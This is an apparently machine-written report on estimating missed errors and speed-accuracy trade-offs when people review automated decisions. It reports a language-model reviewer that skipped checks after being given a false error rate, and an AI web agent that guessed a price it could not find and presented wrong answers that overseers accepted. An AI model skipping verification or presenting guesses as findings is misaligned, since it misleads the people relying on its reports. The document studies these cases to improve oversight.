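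This range is narrower than the one from the 600 re-reviewed files, but it also assumes that reviewers find seeded errors exactly as hard to catch as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. An organisation can reuse old mistakes with names and dates changed, but it only has the ones somebody noticed, and those are probably easier to catch. It can instead introduce errors into correct decisions, but these may be cruder than the software's own mistakes or of a different kind. The mix of seeded errors should match the mix of missed errors that blind re-review finds. If half of the missed errors come from a document that the software misread, about half of the seeded cases should have that fault.

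Reviewers may also recognise the seeded files, and those who want a good score have a reason to try. A seeded file might have a suspiciously short history or an account number from an old series, or a colleague might mention having seen it last week. Suppose reviewers recognise a fifth of the seeded files and get all of those right, while catching 39% of the rest. They will score 51%, and the estimate of missed errors will fall from 246 to about 150. To check for this, a manager can compare the time reviewers spend on seeded and ordinary files, or ask them after the test which files they suspected.

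Too many seeded cases can change how reviewers work. The example's queue has 400 real errors a week, so adding 200 in one week raises the number of errors by half. Reviewers tend to look harder when they meet errors more often, so they may catch more than usual. Spreading the 200 over ten weeks adds only 20 a week to 10,000 cases, which few reviewers would notice.

A seeded case must never lead to a real refusal letter or payment, even if a reviewer approves it. The safest arrangement is a marker that reviewers can't see but that the payment and letter systems check before they act. Someone should test that the marker stops letters and payments with a few trial cases before the exercise starts. The files should use invented people, or at least contact details that lead to the test team, because a conscientious reviewer may telephone the claimant. Afterwards, the organisation has to remove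 the seeded cases from its ordinary counts of reviews and overturns.

The ICO suggests that organisations consider a related exercise it calls "mystery shopping", in which they deliberately supply misleading information when a reviewer disagrees with the AI, to make sure the reviewer's input is meaningful. This tests whether reviewers hold to a correct judgement under pressure. Ordinary seeded cases test whether they notice the error at all, and a reviewer could be good at one and poor at the other.

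### Comparing two independent reviews

In the third method, two people review the same batch separately, and the organisation uses the overlap in their findings to estimate how many errors both missed. This requires neither a nearly perfect re-reviewer nor invented cases. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use a similar one to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

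Suppose Ana and Ben each review the same 2,500 cases from the example's queue. Ana finds 60 errors, Ben finds 50, and 30 errors appear on both lists. Ben found 30 of the 60 errors Ana found, which suggests that he finds about half of all errors. If so, the 50 he found are about half of the total, and the batch contains about 100. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

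Together, Ana and Ben found 80 different errors, counting the 30 on both lists once. That leaves an estimated 20 that neither found. Ana missed about 40 and Ben about 50. These estimates are also subject to chance, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 85 to 115 errors in all, or 5 to 35 missed by both.

Someone has to confirm that the 80 findings are errors before calculating the estimate. If Ana wrongly lists ten correct decisions as errors and Ben doesn't, her count increases to 70 while the overlap stays at 30, and the estimated total rises from 100 to 117.

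The calculation also assumes that Ben is no more likely to find the errors Ana found than the ones she missed. In practice he usually is, because some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose a batch contains 50 easy errors, of which each reviewer finds 80%, and 100 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. Each reviewer finds 50 errors, 40 easy and ten hard. Their lists have about 33 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 50 × 50 / 33, or about 76 errors, when there are 150.

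The estimate of missed errors is too low because Ana's list consists mostly of errors that anybody would find, so Ben finds a larger share of them than he does of all errors. If the file lacks the fact that would expose an error, neither reviewer can find it, and the overlap between their lists gives no sign that it exists. Two reviewers who took the same training course, or who both see the software's answer before they begin, probably miss many of the same errors. A pair with different backgrounds, working without the software's answer, will give a better estimate.

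The estimate can also be too high. If Ana checks only the arithmetic and Ben only the medical evidence, their lists will hardly overlap. But reviewers who do the same job are more likely to miss the same things, so it is sensible to treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Where to sample, and what a clean sample supports

If the cases that matter most are rare, a simple random sample will contain few of them. Suppose two of the 15 wrong approvals were serious errors. The estimate for the whole week would then be 33 serious missed errors, with an interval from about four to nearly 120, which is too wide to be much use to a manager.

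The remedy is to sample more heavily where an error would do the most harm. Say 843 of the 9,843 approvals concern urgent care or very large sums. A random sample of 600 would include only about 51 of them. The organisation could instead take 300 from this high-harm group and 300 from the remaining 9,000. Suppose the re-reviewer finds 15 wrong decisions among the high-harm cases and seven among the others.

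| Group | Approvals | Sampled | Wrong in sample | Rate | Estimated missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High harm | 843 | 300 | 15 | 5.0% | 42 |
| All others | 9,000 | 300 | 7 | 2.3% | 210 |
| Total | 9,843 | 600 | 22 | 2.6% after reweighting | 252 |

The total has to be calculated group by group because each high-harm file in the sample represents about three approvals, while each of the others represents 30. Dividing 22 by 600 would give 3.7%, or 361 missed errors, which is far too many because the high-harm group makes up half of the sample but less than a tenth of the queue. Sampling that group more heavily makes its own figure much more reliable but the total less so, because only 300 files represent the other 9,000 approvals. Every group needs some sampling, however safe it seems, or its errors will go undetected. Regulators sometimes set the share by law, as with the 10% of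 apparently normal cervical slides that US laboratories have to rescreen.

The organisation also needs to re-review a sample of the overturned cases. The hurried reviewers overturned 253 decisions, 96 of which had been correct. If a re-reviewer examines 100 of the 253 and finds that the software was right in 38, the organisation can estimate that there were 96 false overturns and 157 real catches. Without that check, it would count all 253 as catches, and blind re-review would put d at about 51% instead of 39%. The method of seeded cases would instead overstate the number of missed errors, because if 253 catches were 39% of all errors, reviewers would have missed 396.

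A re-reviewer who finds no errors in a random sample can still estimate an upper limit on the rate of wrong approvals. If the true rate is q, the chance that n randomly chosen files are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. So a clean sample of n files supports, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 3/n. Lijo credits this rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that it takes 352 clean audits to support an error rate below about 0.85%.

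If a re-review of 600 approved files finds no errors, the rate of missed errors could still be as high as 0.5%, or 49 among 9,843 approvals. To support a rate below 0.1%, the organisation needs about 3,000 files with no errors found. One error in those 3,000 raises the upper limit to about 0.16%. If the re-reviewer misses a fifth of errors, the upper limit after n files with no errors found rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. A supervisor who checks 20 approvals a month and finds nothing wrong has shown only that the rate is probably below 15%.

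### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on how many errors a sample is likely to contain. When there are thousands of approvals and a few per cent are wrong, as in the invented example, it is best to start with blind re-review of several hundred files. This uses real cases and shows what kinds of error reviewers miss, which seeded cases alone cannot show.

When errors are rare, re-review has to cover many more approvals to find any. If the software were wrong in only 0.1% of the 10,000 weekly decisions and d were still 39%, reviewers would miss about six errors a week, and a sample of 600 approvals would usually contain none. Seeded cases work better because the organisation decides how many errors to plant. Over 13 weeks, reviewers would catch about 51 real errors, and a d of 39% on the seeded cases would imply they had missed about 80. A smaller blind sample, drawn mostly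 from the high-harm cases, can show whether the seeded errors resemble the real ones.

An office that handles 200 cases a month has too few for any sample to be very informative. It can re-review all its approvals for a few months, at least in the categories where mistakes are serious, and pool the results. Capture-recapture is unreliable at this scale. If two reviewers find six and five errors with three in common, the estimated total is 10, but with two in common it would be 15.

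Capture-recapture suits places where two people already review every case, as some clinics do with scans, because the only extra work is confirming the findings and comparing the lists. It is also useful when no one is good enough to act as the reference. Elsewhere, the time it takes is hard to justify. At the detection rates in the example, Ana and Ben would need about 270 hours for their 2,500 cases, more than four times as long as the blind re-review of 600 cases.

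## How much accuracy is lost when reviewers go faster

When experimenters make people review faster, accuracy usually falls, but the size of the drop varies widely. It depends on how hard the errors are to find, who is reviewing and how much time they had to begin with, so an organisation can't rely on a figure from someone else's study. A tool that reduces how much reviewers have to search can also make them faster, and may make them more accurate too.

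The most convincing evidence comes from experiments in which the researcher sets the pace. Reviewers who choose their own pace spend longer on difficult cases, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of difficulty.

### When someone else sets the pace

In *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018) showed 37 undergraduates and 19 pathologists pictures of single white blood cells and asked whether each was a blast cell, a sign of acute leukaemia. No AI was involved. Participants had five seconds per picture in some blocks and one second in others, which was about the median time that three experts had needed.

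The study measures discriminability, which is how well people tell the two kinds of cell apart, regardless of any bias towards one answer. The last column below converts discriminability into the share of answers that someone without such a bias would get right.

| Group | Five seconds | One second | Correct answers implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 1.45 | 1.22 | 77%, falling to 73% |
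| Less experienced pathologists | 2.22 | 1.86 | 87%, falling to 82% |
| More experienced pathologists | 2.73 | 2.50 | 91%, falling to 89% |

The estimated losses in discriminability were at least as large among the pathologists as among the undergraduates. Only the undergraduates' loss was statistically significant, but each group of pathologists had ten members at most, too few to tell a loss of this size from chance. The results therefore don't show that expertise protects people from the effects of haste.

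Trueblood and colleagues also fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to decide. Both students and pathologists made decisions with less evidence under the one-second limit.

Radiologists reading whole scans lost more accuracy. In an experiment by Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five qualified radiologists missed an average of 1.2 major findings in 12 scans at their usual pace, and 3.2 at twice that pace. One of the five missed fewer when reading faster, so the average from such a small group is a rough guide at best. Technicians who screened cervical slides faster also missed more.

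The effect of halving review time depends on how much time reviewers had to begin with. Radiologists missed more cancers on chest X-rays when they saw each image for one second or less instead of four seconds, but looking for longer than four seconds made little difference. They noticed obvious cancers almost every time within a quarter of a second, and missed some subtle ones however long they looked. In such a task, the detection rate rises steeply with viewing time, then levels off below 100%.

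Examiners at the US Patent Office do much longer reviews, spending an average of 19 hours on each application. Frakes and Wasserman's *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* covers about 9,000 examiners and more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion cuts an examiner's time allowance by 10 to 15%. For applications about artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study to 23.4 at the highest. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners don't receive better ones.

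As the same examiners rose from the lowest grade to the highest, the share of applications they granted went up by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the analysis treats experience. The average grant rate was 68%. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to justify.

Which errors increase when reviewers hurry depends on the rules they follow. A patent examiner must give reasons for refusing a patent and otherwise has to grant it, so an examiner who runs out of time approves. Many review queues similarly require reviewers to justify an overturn but let them approve with one click. In those queues, hurrying is likely to cause more missed errors than false overturns.

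Promotion changes more than review time, but other explanations fit the pattern less well. Grant rates eventually fell within each grade and jumped at the next promotion, whereas they would have kept rising between promotions if experience alone made examiners more generous. Pay is a weaker explanation for the same reason, since it also rises within grades. The last two promotions give examiners more power to sign off their own work, but grant rates rose at the earlier ones too.

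It is less certain how many of the extra patents were mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman checked the US decisions against those of the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application. After promotions that cut examiners' time, a smaller share of the US patents also won approval at both offices. This suggests examiners were letting weaker applications through, although another country's decision is an imperfect reference.

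### Why slow reviews can contain more errors

Studies of ordinary working days are harder to interpret. Yee, in *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*, describes an analysis of scans from 564 patients, which neuroradiologists had scored for errors. The odds of an error were 27% higher with higher shift volume and 18% higher with longer reading times. The second result seems to contradict the idea that haste causes mistakes. The article's headline implies that errors slow reading, but the study found only an association.

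A more likely explanation is that difficult scans take longer and are easier to get wrong. Suppose reviewers need an average of two minutes of searching to find an error in an easy case and 12 minutes in a hard one, and they spend three minutes on easy cases and eight on hard ones. On the detection curve used earlier, they catch 78% of the errors in easy cases and 49% in hard ones, so their longer reviews miss a larger share of errors. If a manager blamed slow review and limited everyone to three minutes, detection in the hard cases would fall to 22%.

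The figures on workload have a different weakness. Murphy's *Experts call for guidelines limiting interpretations during busy shifts* reports on 654 neuroradiology reports that contained errors. Radiologists read an average of 34 scans in error-free shifts and nearly 47 in shifts with errors. Part of this gap arises because a busy shift offers more chances to make at least one mistake. Even if every scan carried the same small risk, shifts with errors would be busier on average, and a standard deviation of about 21 scans per shift would be enough to produce the whole gap. The hospital was considering a limit of 40 scans a day, which may be sensible, but these averages can't show that 40 is the right number.

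The same arithmetic could explain a difference that Hanna and colleagues found in almost three million cases, where radiologists read 13 scans an hour in shifts with errors and 11 in shifts without. But among the shifts with errors, the busier ones had higher error rates, which is harder to explain that way. Errors were also most frequent nine or ten hours into a shift, so tiredness may account for part of the apparent effect of speed. Slowing down wouldn't remove that tiredness if reviewers had to stay later to finish.

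As of 2022, nobody had established how many scans a radiologist can read in an hour without losing accuracy, and the evidence was too thin to support a legal speed limit. Lawyers have used reading times in their arguments anyway. In a 2020 case, a radiologist had spent six minutes and 27 seconds on a scan of the head and neck and missed bleeding around the patient's brain. The patient's lawyer said this came to half a second per image, and used the figure to press for a larger settlement. But a radiologist who reads 34 scans a day, with 679 images each, has only about 0.9 seconds per image after calls and breaks. Scrolling through a scan is somewhat like watching a film, and many of the images repeat the same anatomy.

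A short reading time can therefore be a sign of skill, at least with images, and extra time may do harm. Christensen and colleagues found that trainee radiologists' reports late in a search were more often false alarms than real findings. If reviewers of automated decisions behave similarly, a long minimum review time could lead them to overturn more correct decisions while catching few additional errors.

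### Starting from a machine's answer

In most of these studies, people judged the raw material themselves, without a machine's answer to start from.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI's estimates improved accuracy overall and reduced the loss caused by time pressure, although practice may also have helped, because the AI round always came second.

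The experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't raise that rate, but it made the resulting estimates further from the truth, because the experts gave the AI's figure more weight. An organisation that only counted errors would have missed this effect. Where decisions involve amounts, a speed test should also record the size of the missed errors.

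People may also speed up without being told to. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business consultants a task chosen because GPT-4, a 2023 AI model, performed badly on it. Consultants without the model took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them were right. Those with the model took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% were right. A third group, which had the model and an introduction to writing prompts, took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right. Lijo notes that the consultants may have trusted the model too much or had little at stake in an experiment.

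Lijo's experiment, which gave a language model a false error rate, can separate these explanations, though not for people. The costs stayed the same, and only the stated rate changed. When the model was told that 3% of briefs were wrong but 30% actually were, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. Warning the model to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

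People make mistakes for reasons other than a lack of effort. Radiologists, for instance, often look straight at an abnormality and fail to report it.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) found that people with plenty of time can also accept wrong answers. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal and could replay each one as often as they liked. An AI system offered an answer for each recording. Participants had read that it was 96% accurate, but the researchers made it right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

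Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so 58% was also the share of errors they detected, and they could have reached 50% by guessing. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked about changes.

Half the participants had to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, a common recommendation for keeping reviewers alert. In the last block, they got 52% right, compared with 65% for the other half. Their own first answers had not become significantly less accurate, so many of them must have changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In that block, the sound and the picture also came from different recordings, which may have added to the confusion.

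The study shows that giving reviewers plenty of time doesn't guarantee a high d when they trust the system more than themselves. It can't show how speed affects detection, because none of the reviewers were rushed.

### Tools that make review faster

A tighter target and a better tool can raise throughput by the same amount, but the target only cuts the minutes per case, t, and leaves errors as hard to find. A tool that takes reviewers straight to the relevant evidence reduces k, the mean time needed to find an error, so they can spend fewer minutes per case and still catch more errors.

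*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool to help court staff review requests for default judgment, which a creditor can make when someone sued over a debt doesn't respond. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes per request to check more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Six cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the true detection rate for such defects could be almost 40%.

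The researchers built an assistant that says whether each requirement is met and links to the passage that supports its answer. They had 66 law students review 12 cases each, with or without it. Students with the assistant spent 26% less time on each requirement, and their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher. The benefit was greatest where the facts were scattered across many pages. For the requirement to prove the balance of the debt, for instance, errors fell by 62% and time by 30%.

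The evidence that students with the assistant missed fewer errors is weaker. Only 11 of the reviewed cases had a defect serious enough to bar judgment. Students without the assistant rejected eight of these, and students with it rejected nine. The assistant helped more in the 18 cases where the creditor had asked for too much, raising the number caught from 11 to 17. Much of the overall gain came from wrongly rejecting fewer valid requests. Students with the assistant also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. The students had up to ten minutes per case, so the effect at the court's own pace has not been tested.

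A tool can also speed people up without helping them catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on the web by itself. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

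The team then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements for the answer, but the checklist took longer. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. The tasks differed between designs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A final study, with 12 new participants, compared the ordinary display with an improved checklist that linked each requirement to its evidence. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 with the ordinary display. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the checklist and 35 with the ordinary display. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came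 entirely from no longer rejecting correct answers.

Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new display, scoring 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. With so few participants, the time saved could be due to chance. But a manager who had only review times and a satisfaction survey would have called the display a success, even though d was exactly the same.

### Why rare errors are missed more often

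Experiments usually contain far more errors than real queues do. Half of the pictured blood cells were cancerous, and half of the agent's answers in the last study were wrong, whereas only 4% of decisions in the invented example were wrong. This matters because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

One reason is that people who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner. Another is that they demand stronger evidence before objecting, which is reasonable if most objections would be mistaken. The effect can be large even when a reviewer's ability stays the same.

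Suppose a reviewer has a discriminability of 2, slightly below that of the less experienced pathologists, and half of all decisions are wrong. The reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by overturning every decision that seems more likely to be wrong than right. The reviewer then catches 84% of the errors and wrongly overturns 16% of the correct decisions.

In the example's weekly queue of 10,000 decisions, that policy would produce about 1,500 false overturns, because 9,600 of the decisions are correct. The reviewer would make the fewest total mistakes by requiring much stronger evidence to overturn a decision. This would reduce false overturns to about 46 a week, but the detection rate would drop to 28%.

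This policy treats a missed error and a false overturn as equally bad. If missing an error does more harm, 28% is too low, and reviewers need to be told to object on weaker evidence. Giving them more time may not be enough. When Wolfe and colleagues slowed people down in a laboratory search for rare targets, error rates didn't noticeably improve.

A training exercise in which half the cases are wrong will probably overstate how many errors the same people catch in their daily work.

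### Differences between reviewers

Reviewers also differ widely in how many errors they catch. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20%, 25% and 46% respectively when it was wrong.

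The three groups would have looked nearly the same on ordinary accuracy figures. They differed clearly only when the suggestion was wrong. The most experienced readers were then more than twice as likely as the least experienced to resist it, but even they gave the correct rating less than half the time. Rosbach and colleagues similarly found that experts relied less on the AI when they had more experience or more confidence in their unaided judgement.

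Skill also complicates comparisons of speed. Expert radiologists find abnormalities faster than trainees and make fewer errors. Suppose Carla needs an average of two minutes to find an error and Dan needs six. Carla spends three minutes per case and catches 78% of errors, while Dan spends six minutes and catches 63%. If a manager halved Carla's time because she seemed to have some to spare, her detection rate would fall to 53%, even though someone comparing her with Dan might conclude that speed improves accuracy.

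People respond differently to poor conditions too. Patel and colleagues found that most of the 32 newly qualified radiologists they studied made more errors at night than during the day, but ten made fewer. A single speed target for a team will probably be too fast for some and unnecessarily slow for others.

### An in-house speed test

An organisation can avoid most of these problems by deliberately varying the pace. Lijo did this with the AI reviewer by limiting how many lines it could look up in each brief. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A test with human reviewers needs more precautions, since their pace affects real cases and they may notice the test.

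1. Choose three or four time allowances that the organisation might really adopt, such as two, four, six and eight minutes per case.
2. Prepare seeded cases containing the kinds of error that reviewers miss in practice. Have someone outside the test label each as easy or hard before it starts.
3. Divide each reviewer's working time into blocks of about an hour and let a computer assign the allowances to blocks at random. Every reviewer should work at every allowance, at varying times of day.
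4. Distribute the easy and hard seeded cases at random across the blocks, keeping them rare enough that the share of errors stays close to normal.
5. Enforce the allowance with a visible timer, and ask for a verdict when it runs out. Record the time that reviewers actually take as well.
6. Have someone check the real cases from the shorter blocks again before the decisions take effect. If that isn't possible, use closed cases for the whole test.
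7. For each allowance, count the seeded errors caught, and re-review a sample of the other overturned cases to estimate false overturns.

Comparing each reviewer's results at different time allowances removes the differences in skill that made the comparison between Carla and Dan misleading. Random assignment also keeps difficult cases from collecting in the slow blocks. The analysis should group cases by the time allowed, not the time taken, because a reviewer with eight minutes will finish the easy cases in three. Grouping by time taken would therefore mix the effect of time with the effect of difficulty again.

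Suppose 20 reviewers each receive 20 seeded cases, five at each allowance, and half of the 400 cases are easy. At 40 seeded cases a week, the test takes ten weeks and raises the share of wrong decisions in the example's queue from 4% to about 4.4%. The results below are invented.

| Minutes allowed | Easy errors caught | Hard errors caught | Overall d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 81% | 72% to 88% |
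| 6 | 48 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 74% | 64% to 82% |
| 4 | 43 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 63% | 53% to 72% |
| 2 | 32 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 43% | 33% to 53% |

When reviewers spend four minutes on a case instead of eight, the share of hard errors they catch drops from 64% to 40%, while the share of easy errors they catch drops only from 98% to 86%. At two minutes, they miss more than a third of the easy errors as well. If staff can recognise hard cases in advance, for example by the length of the file, they could allow four minutes for easy cases and eight or more for the rest.

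The overall rates apply only to a queue where half of the errors are hard. If blind re-review suggests that 80% of the real errors are easy, the organisation should weight the results to match, which gives detection rates of 91% at eight minutes, 77% at four and 56% at two.

A test of this size can detect large drops but not small ones. The difference between six and eight minutes here could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in d from 63% to 39%, an organisation needs about 70 seeded cases at each allowance. For a fall from 86% to 76%, it needs about 240.

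Even those numbers are somewhat optimistic, because several results from one reviewer provide less information than the same number of results from different reviewers. In Lijo's simulations with 16 workers, 95% intervals that ignored this contained the true value only 88% of the time. Intervals based on how much the result changed when each worker was left out in turn contained it 95% of the time. The intervals in the table don't account for repeated results from the same reviewer, so they should be somewhat wider.

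The results also depend on which errors are chosen. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors in which a figure belonged to the wrong company, but between 44% and 67% of the other kinds. If the software starts making a new kind of mistake, or reviewers get a new display, the old curve may no longer apply. A smaller test comparing the current time allowance with one twice as long would then show whether reviewers need more time.

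## Reporting speed and accuracy together

A speed test produces figures for time and figures for errors, and managers often want one number that covers both. An obvious candidate is correct decisions per hour, which is throughput multiplied by the share of cases that end with the right decision. If reviewers never overturn a correct decision, the formula is:

correct decisions per hour = (60/t) × (1 − p(1 − d))

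In the invented example, software gets 4% of 10,000 weekly decisions wrong. Reviewers who spend eight minutes on each case take 1,333 hours and finish with 9,946 correct decisions, or about 7.5 an hour. At two minutes per case, they take 333 hours and finish with 9,757, or 29.3 an hour. Measured by correct decisions per hour, they are almost four times as productive, but they miss 243 errors a week instead of 54, about 4.5 times as many.

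The number of correct decisions per hour depends mostly on speed, because most of the software's decisions are already correct. The software was right in 96% of cases before review, so the share of correct decisions after review can only lie between 96% and 100%. Catching every error instead of none raises the score by about 4%, while halving the review time nearly doubles it. A reviewer who approved everything at 1.2 seconds a case, the average that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, would catch no errors and score 2,880 correct decisions an hour. The measure is even less useful with better software. If only 1% of decisions were wrong, the reviewers' accuracy could change the score by only about 1%.

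### Combined scores from psychology

Psychologists have a similar problem when they ask people to answer both quickly and accurately. One group may be faster only because it is less careful, so researchers have devised several scores that combine speed and accuracy. In the formulas below, T is the mean time per answer, A is the share of answers that are right, and E is the share that are wrong. The last three columns apply each score to the invented example.

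| Score | Formula | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse efficiency (lower is better) | T / A | 8.04 | 4.06 | 2.05 |
| Rate-correct (higher is better) | A / T | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Linear integrated (lower is better) | T + E × (S_T / S_E) | 8.30 | 4.24 | 2.16 |
| Balanced integration (higher is better) | z_A − z_T | −0.12 | 0.28 | −0.16 |

The inverse efficiency score is the mean time taken for correct answers, increased to account for errors. The rate-correct score is the number of correct answers per minute, which is the same measure as correct decisions per hour in different units. Vandierendonck (2021) notes in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures* that another researcher independently proposed the rate-correct score as the "throughput score".

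The linear integrated score adds a penalty for errors to the mean time. S_T and S_E are the standard deviations of times and errors across individual cases, and the ratio S_T/S_E converts errors into minutes. The table assumes that the standard deviation of review times at each pace is half their mean. In the balanced integration score, z_A and z_T are how many standard deviations accuracy and time are from their averages across all results in the comparison.

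The first three scores strongly favour the two-minute reviewers, which is a known weakness. Liesefeld and Janczyk (2018), in *Combining speed and accuracy to control for speed-accuracy trade-offs(?)*, tested all four scores on simulated people whose ability and caution they could set separately. In their worked example, a hasty group takes 353 milliseconds on average and gets 71% of answers right. An equally able but more cautious group takes 624 milliseconds and gets 98% right. The hasty group does better on the first three scores, but the two groups get the same balanced score.

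Despite this, the inverse efficiency score remains popular. Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk (2026), in *Telephone Games*, found that the sources researchers usually cite for it never endorsed it for general use. A 1983 book used the formula once, as an illustration, and a 1978 chapter that 19 papers cited for it in 2023 doesn't contain it. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* found that the score mostly reflected speed in real data on how well people judge quantities. Stafford et al. (2020) warn that scores that assume a straight-line relation between time and accuracy are likely to mislead when accuracy is near its limit. Accuracy is nearly always near its limit in a review queue, because most of the software's decisions are right.

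Vandierendonck's simulations suggested that the balanced score was sensitive to changes in caution, like the other scores. Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022), in *Same same but different*, found mistakes in that analysis, including the use of response times from wrong answers instead of right ones. After they corrected the mistakes, the balanced score reduced the effect of caution more than the others did, though it didn't remove it. In their own simulations of two conditions that differed only in caution, the linear integrated score showed a significant difference in 85% of experiments and the balanced score in 6.7%, close to the 5% expected by chance.

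But the balanced score removes the trade-off between speed and accuracy, which a manager who sets the pace of review needs to see. In the invented example, the score is almost the same at eight minutes and at two because a large gain in speed offsets a large loss in accuracy. The score gives speed and accuracy equal statistical weight, however much harm a missed error does. It also depends on which other paces are in the comparison. If the organisation added a one-minute pace to the table, the two-minute score would rise from −0.16 to 0.10, even though the speed and accuracy of those reviewers had not changed.

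Combined scores are still useful for some purposes. If an organisation is testing two displays and lets reviewers choose their own pace, the balanced score, with the detection rate on seeded cases in place of overall accuracy, can help show whether one display makes errors easier to find or only makes people more careful. An organisation can also use correct decisions per hour to rank ways of working, after discarding any that exceed a set maximum for missed errors. Correct decisions per hour is also a reasonable measure when errors are common and about equally serious, as in a data-entry exercise.

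### Pairing a measure of speed with a measure of quality

The alternative is to show speed and accuracy side by side. Andrew Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, recommended this in the 1983 book *High Output Management*. In excerpts quoted by Leadership Library, Grove compares using an indicator to riding a bicycle, because people tend to steer towards whatever they are looking at. A manager who watches stock levels will reduce them, perhaps until the company runs short of parts. Grove suggests counting shortages as well, so that the manager sees both the intended effect and its likely side effect. For office work, Grove advises pairing each measure of quantity with one of quality.

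Software teams have used such a pair for years. DORA, a research programme on how teams deliver software, tracks how often a team puts changes into use and how often those changes go wrong. In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey defines deployment frequency as the number of deployments over a given period, or the time between them. The change fail rate, often called the change failure rate, is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as undoing the change or rushing out a fix.

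According to *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026), DORA began in 2014 with four measures and looked for a single quality underlying them, which it called "IT performance". The change fail rate didn't correlate well enough with the other three, so the researchers left it out of that year's definition of IT performance. A single score based on that definition would have omitted failed changes. Since 2015, DORA has grouped its measures under two headings, now called throughput and instability. In 2024 it added a fifth measure, the share of deployments that are unplanned and follow an incident.

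In 2023, DORA also limited its measure of recovery time to failures caused by software changes. The old measure had included outside events such as data centre outages. Review teams need similar care in defining errors, because an appeal that succeeds on new evidence isn't necessarily a missed error.

DORA finds that speed and stability usually go together in software teams, and that the best teams do well on all five measures. The same may not be true of review teams. The finding comes from comparing teams, so differences in skill could hide the harm that hurrying does within each one. Software teams can also divide their work into smaller changes, which Harvey says are easier to understand and to recover from, but a reviewer can't shorten a claimant's file. And a failed deployment usually causes a fault that somebody has to fix at once, while an error that a reviewer misses may never be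 discovered.

The practice of reviewing measures regularly is easier to copy. The UK Health Security Agency's *DORA metrics* requires the agency's software teams to measure and review an older set of four measures at least every two weeks.

### Which figures belong together

In human review, the natural measure to report alongside throughput is the number of missed errors per 1,000 approvals, which indicates the risk to someone whose case a reviewer has approved. In the example, when throughput rises from 7.5 to 30 cases an hour, missed errors rise from 5.6 to 24.7 per 1,000 approvals.

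The error rate after review doesn't show how well the reviewers are working, because it can fall when the software improves even if they catch a smaller share of the errors. The report therefore needs to include that share, the detection rate, as well.

A report on speed and accuracy also needs the false-overturn rate, the share of correct decisions that reviewers changed. Otherwise a team could improve its other two accuracy figures by overturning anything doubtful.

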